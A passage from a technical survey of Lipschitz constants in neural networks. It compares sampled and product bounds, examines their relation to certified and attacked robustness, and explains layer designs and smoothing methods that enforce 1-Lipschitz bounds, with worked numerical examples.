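For any two inputs, the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on L. The Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate, usually gives a better one. Its spectral norm at an input is the most that the network stretches very small changes around that input. L is the least upper bound of these norms over all inputs, so the largest norm in any sample is a lower bound on L. Khromov and Singh compared the two methods on a small network after 50,000 passes through its training data. The largest ratio between two training examples was 8.84, and the largest Jacobian norm was 19.39.

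Sampling is simple but can require a lot of computation. Each photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, requires a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing all of these Jacobians takes almost as much computation as training the network, so they used a subset of the photographs for most of their ImageNet measurements.

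To measure how much a subset misses, they computed the norms for the whole training set on ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier. The largest norm in random subsets of 50,000 photographs averaged 220.5, 21% below the figure for the full set. Subsets of 200,000 gave 249.3, 11% below it. A radius calculated using L from 50,000 photographs would be about 26% larger than one using L from the full set. Even the full set gives only a lower bound on L, so neither radius is a certificate.

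CLEVER, a method Weng and colleagues published in 2018, is designed to correct for this shortfall. It measures slopes at random points near one input, then estimates the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, including at points the sample missed. The estimate relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from shorter records. The result may be above or below the true local constant, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

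Sampled slopes can still prove that a network is sensitive. If the Jacobian norm at a photograph is 220, some very small change to that photograph moves the scores by about 220 times the change's length. But a low norm at every sampled photograph does not rule out a steep slope between them.

### How far apart the bounds are

When a network has only two inputs, dense sampling can leave little uncertainty about its Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh trained a classifier with two hidden layers on 45 points in a plane. The largest Jacobian norm on a grid of a million points covering the whole region was 144.2, and a grid over a region four times as large gave the same value. The largest norm at the training points was 135.8, within 6% of the grid value, because the slope was steepest near the boundaries between classes and some training points lay close to those boundaries. The product bound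 was 389.1, or 2.7 times the grid value.

The gap was far larger for ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. The product bound exceeded the largest sampled norm by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. Dividing a margin by a bound this large gives a radius far smaller than the smallest change an image file can represent.

Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled figure is much closer to the constant for inputs resembling the data, which is the one that matters in practice. They took the 1,000 photographs with the highest norms in ResNet18 and averaged them in pairs to look for steeper slopes in between. The norms rose, but by less than a factor of two. In smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, they also measured slopes at adversarially perturbed images. One network's largest norm rose from 634 to 658, and another's fell from 148 to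 140.

This is good evidence about slopes near real images but weak evidence about the global constant, because both experiments stayed close to the training data and the attack searched for errors rather than steep slopes. Covering the input space with a grid is infeasible in 150,528 dimensions, so the global L of a network like ResNet50 could be anywhere in a very wide range.

The gap between the bounds grows with depth. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons each. From two layers up, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.33 and the sampled bound as depth to the power 2.03. At these rates, doubling the depth multiplies the product bound by about 10 and the sampled bound by about 4, so the ratio between them becomes about 2.5 times as large. The fit covers only four depths, too few to predict the gap in a 50-layer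 network.

Training can also widen the gap. Between the 60th and 90th passes through ImageNet, the fitted trends for ResNet50 imply that the product bound grew about 19-fold while the sampled bound rose by only 22%. The network's slopes at real photographs changed little over this period, but someone who tracked only the product bound would conclude that the network was becoming much more sensitive.

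Width has a less regular effect. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the sampled bound was 148 with 5 channels in the first layer, 756 with 10 and 106 with 40. It peaked near the width at which a network has about as many parameters as training images. Networks of that size have barely enough capacity to fit every example, and wider ones can fit the same examples more smoothly. The product bound also rose and then fell, but in fully connected networks it seemed to rise again at the largest widths, which would widen the gap between the two bounds.

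### Margins and slopes around one image

Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz classifier around the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz model has a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of about 0.34 by the formula M/(√2 L). Its prediction therefore cannot change within a distance more than three times as large, even though its margin is about a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

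The ResNet-56 figures also give a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. A margin changes by at most √2 L per unit of distance, and this margin fell by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, so L is at least 103. A distance of 0.07 is equivalent to changing only about 319 of the image's 3,072 colour values by one level each.

The comparison shows why a large margin alone doesn't indicate robustness. But it covers only one image and two networks, and it doesn't show whether a smaller constant predicts better robustness across many models.

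### Comparisons across networks

In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) trained nine networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The networks had two to four layers and widths of 128 to 512 neurons. Ranking them from smallest Lipschitz constant to largest gave almost the same order as ranking them from highest certified accuracy to lowest, at an l2 radius of 1. The network with the smallest constant, 68.9, had the highest certified accuracy, 87.1%, while the one with the largest, 102.5, tied for the lowest, 58.2%. Clean accuracy varied only from 94.2% to 97.1%, and it was higher in the deeper networks, which had the larger constants.

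Most of this pattern comes from depth. The two-layer networks all had certified accuracies of 86% or 87%, while the four-layer networks had 58% or 59%. The certificates came from interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take under attack. These ranges tend to become looser with every layer, so deeper networks may have scored worse partly because their robustness was harder to prove. The certificates could not have come from L itself, because even with L = 68.9, the margin formula certifies a radius of 1 only for margins above 97.

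The match also fails when the networks differ in other ways. Abuduweili and Liu retrained the four-layer network of width 128 with smaller initial weights, and separately with a strong penalty on large weights. The table compares these versions with some of the original nine.

| Network | Measured L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 512 | 68.9 | 94.4% | 87.1% |
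| 3 layers, width 512 | 81.1 | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| 4 layers, width 256 | 98.1 | 96.8% | 58.2% |
| 4 layers, width 128 | 102.5 | 96.5% | 58.2% |
| 4 layers, width 128, smaller initial weights | 99.7 | 92.8% | 72.0% |
| 4 layers, width 128, penalty on large weights | 40.1 | 94.0% | 84.1% |

The network with L = 99.7 has a certified accuracy almost 14 points higher than the one with L = 98.1. The network with the smallest constant in the table, L = 40.1, has a lower certified accuracy than the one with L = 68.9. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that they left out the margins.

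Their experiment doesn't include accuracy under attack, where the relationship can reverse. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, studied linearity grafting, a technique that makes networks easier to verify. A verifier can follow a ReLU exactly if no allowed perturbation switches it on or off. Otherwise it has to allow for a range of outputs, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Grafting replaces some of these ReLUs with linear functions, which a verifier can follow exactly, and then continues training on adversarial images. Han and Kim chose the ReLUs that contribute most to the local constant of the next layer.

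They compared local l-infinity constants for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same basic design. The attacks and certificates use a budget of 2/255.

| Training | Local constant | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial images | 65.95 | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| To tighten interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| With linearity grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |

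Certified accuracy rises as the constant falls, but the network with the largest constant has the highest accuracy under attack. Its higher clean accuracy explains part of this, since images misclassified before the attack also count as errors under attack. Among the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, 79%, 84% and 79% were still classified correctly under attack, so the network with the smallest constant isn't the most robust by this measure either.

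A smaller local constant probably made robustness easier to prove without making the network harder to attack. The first network could still be the least robust, since its true robust accuracy lies between about 37% and 63%, while that of the grafted network lies between about 52% and 56%. But the attack used 100 steps from each of 100 starting points, so a true figure as low as 37% seems unlikely. The pattern is even clearer in Han and Kim's largest network, where grafting and a related training penalty raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 51.4%, while attacked accuracy fell from 74.1% to 55.8%.

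Liang and Huang found a similar mismatch when they penalised the norms of individual layers. The penalties improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness. They also attacked a published network whose convolutions preserve length, which limits its l2 constant to 1. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 8.4%, while the best adversarially trained networks of the time kept 59.5%. This was a hard test for a network designed around l2 perturbations, because the budget allows an l2 change of up to 1.74. The network's margins were too small for a constant of 1 to protect it at that distance.

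These failures occur partly because L means little without the margins. L even depends on whether the measurement includes the softmax, a final step in many classifiers that turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. In one of Khromov and Singh's experiments, including the softmax greatly reduced the sampled constant but didn't change the predicted classes or the perturbations that alter them.

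Another reason is that L is a maximum, whereas accuracy under attack is measured over the whole test set. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found that a few images had much higher Jacobian norms than the rest. Those few images determine the sampled bound but have little effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that local constants come closer to what an attack exploits, and Xu and Sivaranjani report that their local bounds agree well with robustness.

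*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, between two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers that both have a clean accuracy of about 45%. One was trained with a method that limits the singular values of the weights, and has a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other was trained with a standard method and has a bound of 7,618.8. Under l2 attacks of increasing size on 2,000 test images, the constrained network lost accuracy more gradually and took larger perturbations to fool.

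These bounds use a norm that averages over the entries of a vector. For a network that maps 3,072 colour values to ten scores, they correspond to l2 constants of about 0.87 and 435. The result supports the expected link between L and accuracy under attack, but it comes from only two networks, which were also trained with different optimisers. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true constants may differ by much less than a factor of 500.

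## Methods that enforce a bound

For an ordinary trained network, the computable upper bounds on L are usually too large to certify anything, and sampled slopes give only lower bounds. Designers can instead control the Lipschitz constant of each layer during training so that the product of these constants, which bounds L, stays small, and most aim for a bound of 1.

Some methods only encourage a small Lipschitz constant, by penalizing large ones during training. Others enforce a limit approximately, with an error that shrinks with more computation. The strictest build the limit into the layer's formula, so that it holds for any weights, apart from rounding errors. Even when the limit holds exactly, the network's true Lipschitz constant may be well below it.

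### Penalties

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A penalty is an extra term in that loss. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, use one for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖².

Here Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when WᵀW = I. In that case ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so W preserves the length of every vector and all its singular values are 1. A matrix with more columns than rows cannot satisfy this condition, so its penalty uses WWᵀ instead.

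Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would take too long. Parseval training makes one small correction instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This turns each singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, repeated corrections take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this is the simplest version of Björck and Bowie's 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. It can diverge if the singular values start too high (3 becomes −9, then 351), so they recommend first scaling the matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1.

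A single correction rarely brings the singular values to 1, and the next training step can push them away again. The penalty guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1 only if the penalty reaches zero, although Luo and colleagues write that it ensures this bound. If ‖WᵀW − I‖ is still 0.1, the largest singular value can be as high as √1.1, or about 1.049. Over 50 such layers, the product bound grows to 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8.

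Gulrajani and colleagues (2017) proposed a different penalty, on the slopes of the whole network, for training image generators. It adds (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)² to the training loss at sampled points x, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's single output. This pulls the slope there towards 1, but the slope can still be much larger between samples. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, add that the penalty's effect depends on which points the current generator produces, and that each gradient requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network.

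Weight clipping guarantees a bound on the spectral norm, but a loose one. After each training step, it moves any entry of W outside [−c, c] to the nearest endpoint. The spectral norm of an m × n matrix is then at most c√(mn). For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with c = 0.01, this bound is 10, and only a matrix whose entries all have absolute value 0.01 can reach it. Reducing c to 0.001 would guarantee a norm of at most 1, but most matrices would then have a far smaller norm.

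### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation replaces each weight matrix W with W/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is its spectral norm. Miyato's group introduced it for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant made training more stable. The group was not aiming for robustness, and a rough estimate of ‖W‖ was enough.

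The usual way to compute ‖W‖ is power iteration:

1. Start with a vector u of length 1.
2. Compute Wu. Its length is the current estimate of ‖W‖. Divide Wu by this length to get v.
3. Compute Wᵀv, divide it by its length to get a new u, and return to step 2.

For W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] and a starting vector u = (1, 0), Wu = (2, 0), so the first estimate of the norm is 2.000 and v = (1, 0). Then Wᵀv = (2, 1), which is normalized to give the new u = (0.894, 0.447). This gives Wu = (2.236, 0.447) and a second estimate of 2.280. Another round gives u = (0.857, 0.514) and an estimate of 2.2881, compared with the exact norm of √(3 + √5) ≈ 2.2882.

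The method works because each round multiplies u by WᵀW. In the example, this multiplies the part of u along the most-stretched direction by 5.24 and the part at right angles to it by 0.76, so u turns quickly towards that direction. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. The estimates approach the norm from below, so dividing W by the first estimate would leave a matrix with norm 1.144, and dividing by the second would leave one with norm 1.003.

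During training, one round per step is usually enough, because the weights change slowly and the program can reuse the last u. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) run one round per step for about 200,000 training steps, then 100 rounds per layer before they compute certificates, though the result is still an approximation.

Unlike spectral normalisation, weight normalisation, which divides each row of a weight matrix by its length, can leave a layer with a large spectral norm. For example, a matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10. Miyato et al. point out that weight normalisation fixes the sum of the squared singular values, so a layer stretches one direction the most when all its other singular values are zero. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value, so a layer can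 reach that limit without shrinking the others.

Spectral normalization also changes the weight updates. Because the loss depends on W/‖W‖, the gradient gets an extra term along the direction that W stretches most. When the outputs and the error signal point in similar directions, this term opposes further growth in that direction, which makes the layer less likely to rely on a single feature.

Dividing every matrix by its norm raises small norms to 1 as well as lowering large ones. Dividing W by max(1, ‖W‖/c) instead caps the norm at c and leaves smaller norms unchanged. With c = 1, two matrices with norms 0.5 and 4 end up with norms 0.5 and 1, so their product bound is 0.5. Calculating the certified radius from the limit of 1 for both matrices, rather than from their actual norms, would halve it.

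A program can also cap each singular value separately. The example matrix has singular values 2.288 and 0.874. Dividing by the norm turns them into 1 and 0.382, while capping them at 1 gives 1 and 0.874. Capping keeps more of the weaker direction but requires a full singular value decomposition or an approximation.

### Normalising a convolution

Miyato et al. estimate the norm of a convolution by flattening its kernel, the small grid of weights, into a matrix with one row per output channel and taking that matrix's norm. The matrix maps one input patch to the output at one position. Its norm can be smaller than the convolution's, because neighbouring patches overlap and one pixel affects several outputs.

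For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with all entries equal to 1/3 has a flattened norm of 1, but on an image with the same value everywhere, each output away from the edges is three times the input. A kernel with a single entry of 1 and eight zeros also has a flattened norm of 1, but it only shifts the image without stretching it. For 3 × 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time, the convolution's true constant can be anywhere from one to three times the flattened norm.

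"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" notes in a footnote that a convolution's true norm depends on stride and padding, but differs from the flattened kernel's norm by at most a fixed factor. This is harmless for training a discriminator but matters a great deal for a certificate. If the factor is 3, ten layers could have a product of constants as high as 3¹⁰, or 59,049, even though every flattened norm is 1.

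For a one-dimensional kernel of width 2k + 1, each input value appears in at most 2k + 1 patches, so Cisse et al. divide the output by √(2k + 1) to correct for the overlap. This keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 whenever the norm of the flattened kernel is at most 1. But it also shrinks kernels that needed no correction. At width 3, a kernel that only shifts the signal ends up with a constant of 0.58 instead of 1.

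*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) avoids the problem by running power iteration on the convolution itself. The vector u becomes an array with the shape of the layer's input, the convolution replaces W, and the transposed convolution replaces Wᵀ. The estimates for the kernel of thirds then approach the true constant, which is close to 3 on a large image. This takes more computation than flattening because each round runs two convolutions over a whole input.

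### Why most signals still shrink

A matrix with a spectral norm of 1 preserves length in the direction it stretches most, but may shrink vectors in other directions. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the largest singular value is about twice the factor by which the matrix stretches a typical vector. Once normalised to a spectral norm of 1, such a matrix roughly halves a typical difference between two inputs, and ten of them in a row reduce it to about a thousandth.

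The margins shrink along with these differences, but the product bound stays at 1, so the certified radii become very small even if the classes were far apart in the input. Gradients shrink similarly during backpropagation, which slows the training of the early layers.

Orthogonal layers prevent this because they preserve the distance between any two inputs. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network.

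### Formulas for orthogonal layers

A layer can keep its weight matrix W orthogonal throughout training by computing it as W = Φ(θ), where θ is an unconstrained matrix that the training algorithm adjusts and Φ is a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. Brau and colleagues call this parameterisation. The training algorithm needs no changes, and for ordinary matrices the program can compute W once after training and store it.

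The Cayley transform starts from A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and therefore xᵀAx = 0 for every x. The layer uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The Cayley transform turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into an orthogonal matrix W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. For any vector y, (I + A)y and (I − A)y both have squared length ‖y‖² + ‖Ay‖², so multiplying by (I − A) restores the length that (I + A)⁻¹ removes, and W preserves length. For example, A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] gives W = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], a quarter turn. The matrix inverse takes the most computation. Luo's group notes that the transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that maps some nonzero vector to its negative, such as a half turn in the plane or a reflection.

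The matrix exponential also turns A into an orthogonal matrix:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If A = [[0, −a], [a, 0]], exp(A) is a rotation by a radians. With enough terms, the power series for exp(A) can approximate any rotation to any accuracy, including a half turn. Software has to truncate the series, and stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector in this example by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4), which is 1.118 for a = 1 and 1.00001 for a = 0.1. Skew orthogonal convolutions, which Singla and Feizi published in 2021, apply the series by repeatedly convolving the image. They don't store a single kernel for the exponential, so each extra term adds computation every time the network runs.

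A block reflector, the basis of a type of layer called BRO, uses a tall matrix V instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. W therefore reverses the part of the vector in that space and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the vector's length. For V = (1, 1)ᵀ, W turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). V must have fewer columns than rows, because if it were square and invertible, the projection would be I and W would equal −I whatever the network had learned.

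Designers apply such formulas to convolutions by using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges then becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency. If all these matrices are orthogonal (or unitary, the equivalent for complex numbers), the convolution preserves length exactly. The equivalent ordinary kernel would be as large as the image, so the network computes a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training.

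### Near-orthogonal and residual layers

AOL, short for almost-orthogonal layer, uses a simpler rescaling. It computes θᵀθ, adds up the absolute values in each row to get d₁, d₂ and so on, and divides each column i of θ by √dᵢ. For θ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]],

θᵀθ = [[4, 2], [2, 2]],

so the sums are 6 and 4. Dividing the columns by √6 and √4 gives [[0.816, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], whose singular values are 1 and 0.408.

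The largest singular value of W = θD^(−1/2) never exceeds 1, where D is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ. In each row of D − θᵀθ, the diagonal entry is at least as large as the absolute values of the other entries combined. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖θy‖² ≤ yᵀDy for every y. Setting y = D^(−1/2)x gives ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖². The bound therefore holds exactly and, unlike one from power iteration, doesn't depend on running enough iterations.

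When the columns of θ are orthogonal, AOL only sets their lengths to 1; otherwise it shrinks some directions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training. Its printed formula for AOL omits the square root, however, and would turn 0.1I into 10I.

Residual layers require a different argument. The convex potential layer, or CPL, that Meunier's group designed computes

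x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Where the layer is differentiable, its Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀΛW, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀΛW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is also symmetric, it doesn't lengthen any vector. For example, in one dimension with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

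CPL needs the value of ‖W‖, and Meunier's group estimate it by power iteration. A related layer, SLL, replaces ‖W‖² with the sums from AOL:

x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

By the same argument, its constant is at most 1, but this time no norm has to be estimated. Neither layer has to preserve length, so the network's true constant may be well below the bound. Meunier et al. suggest that this may be why their networks do better under attack than their certificates indicate.

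Their paper also connects CPL with the orthogonal formulas by treating a residual network's layers as short steps along a continuous movement of the input. Moving downhill on a convex function never drives two points farther apart, and one sufficiently short downhill step gives CPL. Moving continuously in the direction Ax, with A skew-symmetric, preserves distances. But a single step to x + Ax does not, because the result has squared length ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖². Applying A to the average of the step's start and end points, instead of to x, gives the Cayley transform, and following the continuous movement exactly gives the matrix exponential.

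### Updates along the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training algorithm to keep them orthogonal, instead of using a Φ inside the network. An ordinary training step replaces the current matrix X with X − ηG, where G is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. The new matrix is usually not orthogonal. For X = I, G = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and η = 0.1, it has a norm of 1.051.

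LipNeXt keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to a rotation. Up to a constant that the step size can absorb, it computes

S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, then X ← X exp(−ηS).

S is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of that exponential with X. In the example, the update rotates X by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The actual algorithm also uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each step. The paper's equations include a step that makes the update skew-symmetric, but its pseudocode omits it. Without that step, the new matrix would not generally be orthogonal.

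Each update is small, so a few terms of the exponential series are enough. If the update's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, the program stops after the squared term. Larger updates get one or two more terms, and those with a norm of 1 or more get the full exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix at the 0.05 threshold, the truncated series stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million. After 10,000 such updates, the error would be about 0.2%.

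To remove these errors, the program computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ once per pass through the training data and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. For stability, it also returns at regular intervals to an earlier X and applies half the sum of the updates made since. Averaging the earlier and current matrices instead would generally produce a matrix that isn't orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a 90° rotation shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length.

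Brau and colleagues know of no such update that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids the problem by using shifts instead of convolutions. Hu's group prove that if a convolution on a single channel moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges, it preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse its sign. For example, a kernel with just two adjacent entries, a and b, scales a constant signal by |a + b| and an alternating one by |a − b|, and both factors can equal 1 only if a or b is zero.

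The theorem requires a kernel much smaller than the image, a condition missing from its statement. For example, on a circular row of four pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves length, though it isn't a shift. This exception doesn't affect LipNeXt, because its shifts are 1-Lipschitz regardless.

In each LipNeXt block, an orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at every pixel. The block then shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Next it applies Rᵀ, another orthogonal matrix and an activation function. Each block lets information travel one pixel further, much as a 3 × 3 convolution does, and all the linear steps preserve vector length.

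### Activations, pooling and sums

Even when a network's matrices are orthogonal, its activation functions can shorten vectors. ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), and a small change to the second number then has no effect. An activation called MaxMin preserves length by replacing each pair of numbers with the larger one followed by the smaller one, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2). Anil and colleagues generalised this sorting to larger groups in 2019 under the name GroupSort. Sorting can bring two vectors closer together, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (1, 0), but it never moves them further apart.

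LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels by default and leaves the rest unchanged. If it is applied to half the channels instead, it is the same as MaxMin apart from a rotation before and after, because the larger of p and q is (p + q + |p − q|)/2. The choice of activation affects which functions a constrained network can represent.

Batch normalisation can push a network over its Lipschitz bound even when the other layers are constrained. It divides each feature by its standard deviation over the training data and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the factor is 1, the feature is stretched tenfold. A designer has to include this scaling in the bound, limit it, or leave out the division. The same applies to rescaling the input. If a program divides colour values by 0.25 before they reach a 1-Lipschitz network, the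 whole system has a Lipschitz constant of up to 4.

Max pooling, which takes the maximum of each patch of an image, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the patches don't overlap. With 3 × 3 patches placed two pixels apart, however, one pixel can belong to four patches, and changing it can change four outputs by the same amount, so the constant is 2. Averaging an 8 × 8 grid has a constant of 1/8, so it shrinks every signal at least eightfold. LipNeXt instead takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which has a constant of 1 and gives an output with the same length as the input.

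The sum x + g(x) in a residual layer can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz. Cisse's group replaces the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), where α is between 0 and 1. This keeps the constant at or below 1, but the two parts can partly cancel, which can bring it well below 1. According to Luo's group, joining two outputs with constants L₁ and L₂ into one longer vector gives a constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²). Joining two copies of the same vector therefore requires dividing by √2 to avoid increasing the constant.

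Meunier's group increases the number of channels by adding channels of zeros and reduces it by dropping channels, and neither operation can increase a distance. The final division by length in an embedding must still be handled separately.

### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network trained only to classify correctly can have margins, and therefore certified radii, close to zero. Brau and colleagues describe loss functions that also require a margin. For L = 1 and a target radius ε = 36/255, the required margin is √2 · ε, or about 0.20. A hinge loss adds a penalty equal to any shortfall from this margin.

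GloRo (Leino et al., 2021) instead adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε. If the top two real classes score 1.0 and 0.9, with L = 1 and ε ≈ 0.14, the artificial class scores 1.1 and wins, which counts as an error. Training can correct this by widening the gap between the real classes or by reducing L. With the same two scores and L = 0.4, the artificial class scores 0.98, so GloRo certifies the prediction. GloRo therefore doesn't have to fix L in advance, but it does need a valid upper bound on it.

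### Averaging over Gaussian noise

All the methods so far change the network's layers or the way they learn. Gaussian averaging works with any embedding f whose vectors have length at most F. It replaces f(x) with

g(x) = the average of f(x + z),

where each entry of the noise z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Even if f jumps suddenly, g changes smoothly, because nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

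To bound L, move x a very small distance h in a direction v of length 1. This is equivalent to leaving x in place and moving the centre of the noise by hv. The probability density at z then changes by a fraction h⟨z, v⟩/σ², so g changes by

h · (average of f(x + z)⟨z, v⟩)/σ².

The length of f is at most F, so the length of this change is at most hF/σ² times the average of |⟨z, v⟩|. Since v has length 1, ⟨z, v⟩ is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Dividing by h gives

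L ≤ F√(2/π)/σ.

For F = 1, the bound is 7.98 at σ = 0.1 and 0.80 at σ = 1. No smaller constant works for every f, because in one dimension, an embedding that outputs F for positive numbers and −F for negative ones has a slope equal to the bound at 0 after averaging.

Wu and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result that also takes into account that two averaged vectors can never be more than 2F apart. Their certified radius for a search with margin d is

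2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For F = 1 and σ = 1, a margin of 0.3 gives 0.188, the same to three decimals as d/(2L). A margin of 1 gives 0.637 instead of 0.627.

More noise lowers L but can also lower d. If the vectors for an image's noisy copies point in different directions, their average is short, and the averages for different images tend to lie closer together. The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 1, its typical length is √150,528, or about 388. A network trained only on clean images may produce useless vectors for such noisy inputs, so Wu's group also train networks on noisy images.

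The average cannot be computed exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it from n random copies, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/√n. The certificate therefore holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty. For vectors of 128 numbers and a 1% chance of error, the formula in *RetrievalGuard* subtracts 0.068 from the margin when n = 100,000 and 0.215 when n = 10,000. With σ = 1, a measured margin of 0.3 then certifies a radius of 0.145 with 100,000 copies and 0.053 with 10,000, compared with 0.188 for an exact average. Wu's group used 100,000 copies, which took about three minutes per image on one graphics processor.

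Randomized smoothing for classifiers averages the predicted classes over noisy copies of the input, instead of averaging the embedding vectors. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the classifier assigns the copies to the top class with probability p and to the runner-up with probability q, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹ of each averaged probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

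### The methods compared

In the table, "exact" means that the stated limit holds for any weights, apart from rounding errors.

| Method | How it limits the constant | Kind of bound | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | Pulls singular values towards 1 | Encouraged | Small excesses multiply across layers |
| Sampled gradient penalty | Pulls slopes at sampled points towards 1 | Encouraged | Slopes between the samples can be steep |
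| Weight clipping | Limits each entry of a matrix | Exact | Very loose for most matrices |
| Spectral normalisation, flattened kernel | Divides by the norm of the flattened kernel | Approximate for matrices; up to 3 times too low for 3 × 3 convolutions | Ignores overlapping patches |
| Spectral normalisation, whole convolution | Divides by a norm from power iteration | Approximate | Most signals shrink |
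| Cayley transform, block reflector | Computes an orthogonal matrix from free weights | Exact | Matrix inverses, and Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| Matrix exponential | Computes a rotation from free weights | Exact for the full series, approximate when truncated | More terms take more computation |
| AOL, SLL | Rescales by the row sums of θᵀθ | Exact | Some signals may shrink |
| CPL | Subtracts a scaled residual term | Exact if ‖W‖ is known, approximate with power iteration | Some signals may shrink |
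| LipNeXt | Rotates orthogonal matrices during training | Exact apart from truncation errors | Cannot train convolution kernels |
| Gaussian averaging | Averages vectors over noisy inputs | Exact for the true average, probabilistic for an estimate | About 100,000 network runs per image |

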